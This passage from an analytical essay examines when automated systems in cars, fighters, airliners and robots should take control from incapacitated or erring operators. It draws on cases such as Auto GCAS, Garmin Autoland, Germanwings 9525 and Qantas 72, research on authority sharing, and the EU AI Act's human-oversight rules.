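EU rules do not require the car to do anything more if the driver ignores the two warnings. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, encourages manufacturers to go further. Under criteria it introduced in 2023, a driver counts as unresponsive if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a warning, or if their eyes are closed or off the road for at least six seconds. Its 2026 ratings give driver monitoring more weight, include signs of impairment by alcohol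 or drugs, and reward cars that can make a controlled stop on their own. Manufacturers can sell a car that does not meet these criteria, but it will score lower.

The rules are stricter for cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets out the whole sequence. The car must look for at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If the driver loses consciousness just after giving such signs, the slowest sequence the regulation allows is roughly this:

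| Time since the last signs of the driver | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0–30 seconds | Keeps driving and treats the driver as available |
| 30 seconds | Gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 seconds | Asks the driver to take over |
| 49 seconds | Makes the request more insistent |
| 55 seconds | May begin to stop, with its hazard lights on |

At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres before it began to slow down. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum the regulation allows for this manoeuvre, it would then take another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. The delay before braking is acceptable only because the car is still driving itself competently, and it would be fatal in an ordinary car whose driver had fainted.

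Waiting before stopping the car gives the driver time to respond and avoids unnecessary stops when the driver was only sitting still. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Some cars can change lanes or reach the hard shoulder first, which is safer but requires the automation to do more.

### A fighter that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Pilots can black out in hard turns, become disoriented or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

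The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, at the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the normal force of gravity. A pilot who intended to recover would normally have started by then, so the system can infer failure without measuring the pilot or determining whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or lost.

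Simple physics shows how late it can wait. An aircraft flying at speed v in a dive at angle γ, and pulling up at n times the force of gravity g, loses a height of roughly

v² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1)).

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height in a 5g pull-up. If it first takes one second to roll level, it loses another 125 metres, so the system has to act at about 340 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A warning that gave the pilot four seconds to respond would have to sound 500 metres higher. Fighter pilots dive through such heights on purpose, so they would hear many unnecessary warnings.

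The Auto GCAS developers ranked avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The pilot can override the system. On the F-35A, it first prompts the pilot to act, takes temporary control if the pilot doesn't respond, and then returns control, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

In one recorded case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The F-16's automatic system began to roll the aircraft upright as the student regained consciousness and pulled harder on the controls, adding to the system's manoeuvre.

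In the latest count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). The company's own page gives the same numbers next to plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be several years old. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot was disoriented over Alaska in June 2020, bringing the total to at least 15 aircraft.

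These saves are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because the system waits so long that few of the aircraft would have recovered without it. If the system intervened earlier, the count would include many dives that the pilot was about to end anyway. However, the count leaves out unwanted pull-ups, so it doesn't measure the harm the system causes.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Confirming that capability would require knowing both how many aircraft the system has saved and how many have crashed with it on board.

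Airliners rely on terrain warnings, but the pilots have to pull up themselves, so a warning cannot help if they are unconscious. The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) credits this technology with a 98% fall in airline crashes into terrain over two decades. Warnings can therefore work very well, at least where two trained pilots are there to hear them. Business aircraft still had 38 such accidents between 2017 and 2025, which killed 114 people.

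More air forces are adopting automatic recovery. Israel will install it on its F-16s and the US Navy on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Emergency autoland

Pulling up gives an unconscious pilot time to recover, but not every pilot will recover. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in May 2020, can land a light aircraft or small business jet. It starts when someone on board presses a button, when the pilot has not touched the controls for a certain period, or when the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio announcements, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

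Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

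Both pilots were conscious throughout. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* points out that they could have switched the system off, but they chose to leave it on and monitor it. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems, which meant the pilots could either let Autoland do everything or take back full control. They might have preferred to keep the automatic descent and handle the radio themselves.

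The system meanwhile reported "pilot incapacitation" to air traffic control. It had detected low cabin pressure, which often incapacitates pilots, and reported the incapacitation as fact. Another pilot heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic. That response was safe, but in other circumstances a false report that nobody is flying could lead controllers to disregard a pilot who is trying to help. The system could accurately have reported that it had engaged after a loss of pressure and that the pilots' condition was unknown.

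In October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported that this was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency. The system continues to spread to new aircraft, including the Pilatus PC-12 Pro. Both US and European regulators have certified the PC-12 Pro's version, according to *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (Daleo, 2026).

One success is almost no evidence of reliability in service. By the same calculation as for the driver tests, even a system that worked only 5% of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The evidence for Autoland's reliability comes instead from certification and test flights. Loss of pressure triggered this landing, so there is still no in-service evidence that Autoland can recognise an incapacitated pilot from their inactivity.

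### The second pilot

Airlines have long put two pilots in the cockpit, which lets one detect the other's failure and take over. European rules require two on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Each pilot checks the other's decisions and can fly the aircraft alone.

People can be surprisingly slow to notice that an operator is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated. Fellow crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. Vague answers or a failure to scan the instruments are less obvious than a collapse.

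Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for perhaps two to two and a half hours at a time. This would reduce the number of pilots an airline needs on long flights. Rutten and colleagues used surveys, industry interviews and two simulator experiments to study whether it could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

An automatic monitor would have to replace the second pilot's attention, but inactivity is a poor sign of incapacity because a healthy pilot may not touch anything for long periods during the cruise. The monitor could prompt the pilot to respond from time to time, like the vigilance device in a train cab, although the prompts could interfere with other tasks. Pilots would not accept devices attached to their bodies, which probably rules out heart and brain measurements, including the heart-rate half of the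 Toulouse tunnelling detector.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot instead, say every 15 minutes. If the pilot became incapacitated at a random moment, the next visit would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as the colleagues took in the 1971 study. The crew might still miss a subtle problem, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Being alone also makes failure more likely. In one of the experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In another, a pilot handling a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. The experiments were small, but they show both kinds of failure that a second pilot is there to prevent.

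The sleeping pilot is also a poor fallback operator just after waking, when people think less clearly. Earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for this "sleep inertia". After a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Pilots dealing with an engine fire in the simulator did not show worse performance after a single-pilot period, but by then the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit.

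The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. Its five main concerns were monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. EASA did not show that flying with one pilot must always be less safe, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they are developing. But it put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits first with two pilots on board.

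It makes sense to test a monitor that detects pilot failure before removing the second pilot. With two pilots aboard, engineers can compare the monitor's alarms with what the other pilot sees, and a missed alarm need not cause an accident. If an airline removed the second pilot first, nobody would be there to catch the monitor's early failures.

Rules for flying alone also depend on operators following them. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew an authorisation that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

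### A pilot who means to crash

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the Airbus A320 was cruising over France. The co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly, the captain tried to break the door down, and the terrain warning sounded. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. France's accident investigators concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

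The warnings all worked but could not help, because the co-pilot already knew what they indicated. The autopilot also worked, following an instruction to fly lower than the mountains ahead. An automatic recovery system with a pilot override would not have helped either, because the co-pilot could have used the override to cancel the recovery.

Having two pilots was a strong safeguard against illness and error, but the co-pilot waited until the captain had left. The chance that the captain would be unavailable was low at a random minute of the flight but close to 1 at the minute the co-pilot chose. A designer who multiplies the two pilots' ordinary failure rates leaves out this dependence.

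The reinforced cockpit door made things worse. Airlines had strengthened these doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the lock let the person inside refuse entry because its designers assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit.

The investigators found that the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet several times on the previous flight, also while alone. Nobody noticed, because the aircraft was already descending normally. A system that compared selected altitudes with the terrain could have flagged these selections. It could also reject them, but pilots would then need another way to descend if the terrain data were wrong.

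Most of the measures that followed concerned people rather than the aircraft. EASA at first recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, then let airlines decide after assessing the risks. EU rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them and to give pilots access to a support programme. The investigators also asked for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, because doctors had treated the co-pilot for mental illness without telling the airline. These measures are meant to prevent a deliberate act days or months beforehand, but an ordinary lapse could not be predicted that far ahead.

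Flying with one pilot would make this risk harder to control, because the other pilot would be away for hours rather than minutes. EASA says a Smart Cockpit would need a solution to security threats. A remote crew that could take over might be a solution, but it would also give attackers a new target.

### When a machine may act without consent

A common principle of aviation and car design is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has argued for years that machines should sometimes take authority without the operator's approval. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probabilities to make this argument in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They accept that the principle is often right, but note that people have limited abilities and that some emergencies leave no time for a person to understand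 a warning and act on it.

A driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply, or start to do something dangerous, such as changing lanes into the path of a faster car. In either case, the machine can warn the driver or act itself.

When a driver fails to brake, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

P(hazard detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds to the warning).

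Automatic braking does not depend on the driver responding to a warning in time, so it prevents at least as many accidents as warnings do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car detects 95% of real hazards and correctly recognises 99% of the time that the driver is not braking. Automatic braking would then prevent 94% of the accidents. Warnings would prevent 66% if drivers responded in time to 70% of them.

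The calculation assumes that the two detectors are independent and that the brakes always work. It also leaves out the times when the machine will brake even though the road is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise that such false braking is worse than a false warning, since another car may hit the braking car from behind.

Suppose that in one million traffic situations, the driver fails to brake for a real hazard ten times, and the car wrongly detects a hazard in one safe situation out of 10,000. Automatic braking would prevent 9.4 accidents and warnings would prevent 6.6. Each system would also activate falsely about 99 times. Assuming false warnings are harmless, automatic braking is better only if the average false braking does less than 1/35 as much harm as an accident.

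The result changes if the car waits as long as possible before judging the situation. It can then collect more evidence and make fewer mistakes, but the driver has less time to respond to a warning. If waiting cuts false detections to one in 100,000 and successful responses to 30%, and automatic braking can still prevent the accident, braking prevents 6.6 more accidents than warnings do, with about ten false activations. Braking is then better as long as a false activation does less than about two thirds as much harm as an accident. Auto GCAS relies on the same effect of waiting.

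The argument is weaker when a machine prevents a driver from doing something. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, where the machine ignores the driver's steering for a while, from soft protection, where the wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents if the machine detects a real danger. If the machine is wrong, hard protection may block a safe lane change, or even a necessary one. The machine must also guess the driver's intentions, perhaps from glances at the mirror, whereas it can easily tell whether the driver is pressing the brake.

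In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to act. They did not fully accept "hard protection", which blocked a lane change, although it prevented more accidents and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people tolerate a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

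The case for machine authority holds only when safety is at stake and the person is too late or about to do something that does not fit the situation. The machine's errors must also do less harm than the accidents that it would prevent and a warning would not. Where the machine may be wrong, Inagaki and Sheridan favour letting the person take authority back, as soft protection does.

These conditions undermine the argument that operators should always have final authority because they are responsible, though they don't settle who is responsible afterwards. If a driver has half a second to respond, giving them final authority makes them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

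### When the machine is wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many were injured because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

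The pilots were flying correctly. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report, one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending false spikes in its readings, including the angle of attack. From these, the flight computers wrongly detected an imminent stall and pushed the nose down to protect the aircraft.

The 737 MAX software relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, while the A330 compared three. When a reading jumped, the A330's computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present just as that period ended, they could accept it as real. Airbus had not tested this pattern of failure, and one faulty unit could move the aircraft even though the other two sensors were correct.

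The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s, and Airbus changed the software. The accident shows that even a very rare fault in a protection system can injure over a hundred people within minutes while the crew is doing everything right. Stall protection may still do more good than harm, but this is hard to measure because nobody can easily count the stalls it has prevented.

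False braking is more common in cars, though usually less serious. In October 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused a communication fault between two chips. The fault could trigger false collision warnings and sometimes unexpected braking. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into other Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking while driver assistance was in use. Complaints are a poor measure of frequency, since many drivers never report a brief event and publicity can encourage others to report one.

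US rules adopted in 2024 for automatic emergency braking include two tests for false activation. The car has to drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking hard. These tests can identify cars that would be a danger every day, but they cover only two known causes of false braking. No short test can show that a car brakes falsely less than once in, say, a million kilometres.

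Engineers can reduce false braking by giving the machine less authority, but the system then depends on the operator again, which the machine was meant to prevent. Uber's one-second pause before braking had this effect in Tempe.

### Designing a takeover that may be mistaken

A machine needs good evidence before it takes control, and two detectors are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each give a false alarm in one case out of 1,000, and the machine acts only when both agree. If the detectors are independent, it will act wrongly once in a million cases. With even low dependence, as defined in the THERP formula, it will do so about 50 times as often. Requiring agreement also makes the machine miss more real failures. If two independent detectors each catch 95% of them, both will catch only about 90%.

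Flight 72 shows that the software that compares the sensors has to be independent too. The machine should also use evidence that is independent of whatever misled the operator, such as a poor camera picture. For example, an aircraft can check its height against a terrain map without relying on what the pilot can see, though it must know its own position.

A late intervention is less likely to interrupt an operator who has a plan. Waiting works for Auto GCAS because its developers can calculate how long recovery takes and the aircraft can pull up hard. A machine should intervene earlier if recovery is uncertain, or if it can act gently well in advance. For example, stopping early does little harm when a remote robot has lost its operator in the middle of an empty field.

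Keeping the intervention brief limits how long a machine that takes over wrongly can do harm, but the injuries on flight 72 happened within seconds. A designer can also limit how far the machine moves the controls, as Boeing eventually did on the 737 MAX, although too tight a limit may leave the machine unable to prevent the accident. Autoland has to keep control for as long as the pilot is unconscious, so it depends more on being easy to switch off. In a less extreme emergency, partial help would be useful, with the pilot choosing which tasks to take back.

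The machine also needs to tell the operator what it is doing and why, since someone who wakes up during an unexplained manoeuvre may fight it. It has to distinguish a deliberate override from the pressure of an unconscious operator slumped against the controls. To do so, it can require a specific action, such as pressing a button or holding the wheel while looking at the road. Each extra requirement makes an accidental override less likely but delays an operator who urgently needs control.

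No single override rule would have suited both Qantas flight 72, whose crew needed to be able to overrule the computers at once, and Germanwings flight 9525, whose passengers needed a computer that the co-pilot could not overrule. The designers of Auto GCAS and Autoland let the pilot override the system. This protects against the machine's errors but leaves colleagues, doctors and employers to guard against deliberate acts by the pilot.

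## Where human and machine should not be treated alike

In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (2012), Gros, Tessier and Pichevin repeated the complaint that designers neglect the operator's failures, and set out to consider the human and the artificial agent "in the same way". Taken literally, that goes too far, because people and machines have different abilities and only people can answer for a death.

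### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, in a report on air traffic control in the United States, compared what people and machines did better:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
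| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning from cases to a general rule | Reasoning from rules, including calculation |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many different things at once |

Engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and used it to divide tasks between people and machines. Parts of it are out of date, since machines now recognise many patterns better than people do. But people and machines still have different strengths, and agents with different strengths fail in different ways. An operator whose attention fades after half an hour needs a different remedy from a sensor that sends false spikes.

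Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 to the way designers use such lists. Automating a task changes the person's work, because the person now has to set up the machine, watch it and interpret its behaviour, and can make new mistakes in doing so. Designers overlook this when they assume that each agent's strengths and weaknesses are fixed, and that they can move a task from one column to the other without changing anything else. Woods and Klaus Christoffersen called the belief that a machine can simply replace a person the "substitution myth".

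Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver misses one hazard in 1,000. A new system handles 99% of hazards, and the driver watches for the rest. A designer who keeps the old figure for the driver would expect the pair to miss one hazard in 100,000. But if the driver, who is now only monitoring, misses one in five of the hazards that the system leaves, the pair misses one in 500, twice as many as the driver missed alone.

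The objection counts against any design that gives each agent a fixed reliability score. Designers still have to study the operator, and they have to do it again whenever they change the robot.

### Accidents that people prevent

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes Safety-I, in which a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong, from Safety-II, in which it is safe if as many things as possible go right. Analysts study failures under Safety-I, and under Safety-II they also study ordinary work. Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust what they do to the conditions they find. These adjustments usually make the work succeed, but occasionally they cause an accident. A designer who looks only at the accidents may restrict operators so tightly that they can't make the useful adjustments either.

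This adds something to the problem of unrecorded rescues. Some rescues are from faults that nobody had listed, so they don't appear in the safety estimate even if the analyst knows exactly how reliable the operator is. In the earlier net-risk comparison, a designer can count in m only the failures that the analysis has identified. If the robot also has u unlisted failures an hour, and the operator corrects a share s of them, the operator adds risk only when

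t × c > m × (1 − h) + u × s.

The operator in the earlier example caused 0.001 accidents an hour and prevented 0.0008. If there are also 0.0005 unlisted failures an hour and the operator corrects half of them, the operator prevents 0.00105 accidents an hour in total, which makes the system slightly safer than it would be without an operator. Nobody can know the rate of unlisted failures in advance, but once the robot is in service, a company can check how many of its operators' interventions were for failures missing from the hazard analysis.

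Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticized Safety-II, arguing that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a caricature because safety engineers have long designed systems to work properly instead of just studying accidents. Safety-II also risks giving operators too much credit. Tesla's remote drivers were improvising too when they hit a fence, a barricade and a tree stump. A fair count would include each agent's failures and rescues, which makes it more symmetric than a count of failures alone.

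### Who can answer for an accident

Gros and colleagues distinguish causal from moral responsibility. A faulty toaster that starts a fire is causally responsible for it. A soldier who willingly shoots an innocent person is morally responsible, because the soldier decided to do it and others can judge that decision.

One proposal is that an operator with authority over an armed robot should answer for any accident its use causes, much as a master answers for a servant. This rule is simple, but it could make the operator a moral crumple zone, blamed for a design fault they had no means of noticing.

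They are more tentative about cases where the robot has authority. They suggest a contract between robot and operator, based on the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Each agent would monitor the other and take authority if doing so could prevent a violation. An agent that noticed the other aiming at a civilian and did nothing would be as responsible as the one aiming.

The contract treats human and robot alike until one of them breaks it. An operator who broke it would face legal consequences, whereas engineers would replace the faulty part of the robot's program or hardware. The repair may prevent another accident, but it does not hold the robot accountable for the one that happened. Gros and colleagues accept that no robot yet meets the requirements for moral responsibility. The manufacturer, the commander or the operator still has to answer for what the robot does.

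Responsibility can therefore stay with people even when control moves to a machine. Palanque's *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* describes a framework in which designers decide separately who does each task, who has authority, who may transfer control and who is responsible. In this framework, an agent is at least partly responsible if it influences the result, so a machine can be responsible in this sense, which is close to causal responsibility. Palanque also sets out a scale of seven types of collaboration. In the middle type, which is fully symmetric, person and machine delegate tasks to each other and share authority and responsibility. Control, authority and responsibility move together from person to machine along the scale, although the framework gives designers no reason to tie them.

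### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

European law gives the job of oversight to people. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
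- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The law names one kind of operator failure, automation bias, but its remedy, awareness, is weak. In the test-track experiment, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle even though they had been explicitly told about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The list also has no item for an overseer who is absent, ill or malicious, though the law requires oversight to address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

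The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, is stricter. With some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 5% of false matches and their errors are independent, 0.25% get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake. With high dependence in THERP's sense, about 2.6% of false matches get past both.

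An operator's bias also depends on workload and training, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) largely controls. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unequally the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between providers and deployers.

Traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for human oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An engineer can confirm that a stop button works, but only trials with people can show whether they press it in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

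#### When the duty applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 because of such delays. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. It will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after those dates.

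Most industrial robots will come under similar duties indirectly. The same regulation removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules about AI safety components.

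#### Whether oversight helps

Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They draw on Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, who argues that oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. They also cite a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not better.

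This fits the earlier net-risk calculation for a better robot. But average performance on decisions is a poor guide to rare emergencies. An overseer who makes a system slightly less accurate every day could still be worth having if they stop one disaster. Wilson and colleagues also make an exception for robots, where the operator is in a real loop, receiving sensor data and sending back commands that change what the robot does.

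### Is the robot a teammate?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates, partners or collaborators. He argues that these words suggest that machines share responsibility that belongs only to people and organisations. He says the words also encourage designers to imitate people instead of building tools that do what people cannot. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "control centres".

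Shneiderman also rejects the assumption, built into scales like Sheridan and Verplank's, that more automation must mean less human control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. For similar reasons he dislikes the phrase "human in the loop", which puts the person at the edge of the machine's process. Wilson and colleagues reply that the alternative, "computers in the loop", is misleading in the same way.

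*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) summarises another criticism, that talk of collaboration can hide the human labour behind an AI system or give the machine credit that belongs to people. A robotaxi passenger, for example, may think the car is driving itself when somebody in a control room has just told it what to do.

Researchers who use the word "teammate" mostly mean that people should be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. Shneiderman would hardly object to any of that. His disagreement with them is over whether the machine should ever direct the person. His argument is strong on responsibility but weaker on this question. A tool that acts only on commands cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a machine can take over in an emergency without anyone calling it a teammate.

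### The pair as one system

Hollnagel and Woods avoid the question of equality by analysing the person and the machine as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system. They focus less on what happens inside each member than on whether the unit keeps control of its situation. In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, they draw the unit's boundary according to the purpose of the analysis. The unit should include whatever is important for keeping control and can itself be controlled. The weather matters to a flight, but the crew cannot control it, so it belongs to the environment.

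Analyzing human and machine as a single system suits failures in which each member did its job. When Onera's Ressac headed for the wrong waypoint, the software had followed its rules and the safety pilot had flown safely, but the system as a whole had lost track of its plan. For the Tempe crash, an analyst could define the system as the car and the safety driver, or also include Uber's managers and their staffing decisions.

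A wide boundary can also make it unclear who or what is responsible for a failure. A designer who knows only that the human and machine together lost control still has to examine the task step by step to find which display or rule to change.

### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a method for doing this in *Coactive Design*. They treat the person as a full participant in the work, not just a source of commands, and say this makes design considerations "symmetric, although the capabilities of each may not be". The designer divides a task into steps and, for each step, rates each agent both as the one doing it and as the helper.

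| Colour | Agent doing the step | Agent helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not every time | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Has to supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The designer then chooses which forms of help to support and works out what each agent must be able to observe, predict and direct. Some help is essential, while other help is optional, such as a warning about something the partner has not noticed.

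#### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. For picking up the hose, the assessment was roughly this:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design had to provide |
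|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can do it easily from the video | A virtual hose that the operator places in a 3D model, so the robot knows where the real one is |
| Walk to it | Has to balance without help | Can add little because of the delay | A reliable walking algorithm |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A virtual arm that shows the result before the robot moves |
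| Check the grip | Cannot | Can, with a good view | A 3D view from any angle, since the hand hides the hose |

In the third step, either agent can do the work and either can help. The operator sees the robot's error when the virtual hose drifts from the real one, and corrects it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator directs the real arm by dragging the virtual one, which turns from green to red if the real arm cannot reach a position, so the operator can predict what will happen.

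The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly, and it kept the operator from checking the grip, which the robot could not do itself. Showing each movement in advance did not solve the problem, because any failure still meant recording the script again. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. The substitution objection predicts such problems, since the designers had automated the movement without considering what else the operator had been doing.

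#### Results

The team used 50 scripts over five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times per run to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered every time. These figures are unusual because they include successful recoveries.

A designer who judges features by how often people use them could remove an essential one. The virtual arm accounted for 99% of arm commands. For the other 1%, the operator moved individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs of the hose task.

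The team placed first out of 26 despite 12 falls, scoring 52 points out of 60 against the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of coactive design, because the teams also differed in their software and skill. Johnson and colleagues entered the competition themselves, and they acknowledge that a creative designer could have produced the same features without the method. Roboticists still use the method; for example, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its interfaces for expert operators on the same principles.

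The competition also left out most of the operator failures that matter in service. Runs lasted up to 30 minutes, and the operator was skilled, busy and always present. A yellow rating means that an agent sometimes fails, but it doesn't show how often, or whether the agent fails when its partner does. A designer who rates operators only when they are performing well still accounts for the robot's failures and neglects the operator's, even with a more detailed table.

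Turning the colours into numbers does not solve this. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) scores green as 3, yellow as 2, orange as 1 and red as 0, and adds up each agent's scores. On a four-step task, an agent with three greens and a red would score 9 and one with four yellows would score 8, even though the first cannot finish the task without help and the second usually can.

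### Which parts of symmetry survive

Despite all of these objections, a designer can still scrutinize human and machine equally, asking how each fails, how often it fails when the other has already failed, and what would catch the failure. The methods will differ, because an operator can't be bench-tested like a sensor, but the designer should not assume that either is 100% reliable. Dekker and Woods give a reason to repeat these questions after every change, and Hollnagel gives a reason to count rescues as well as failures.

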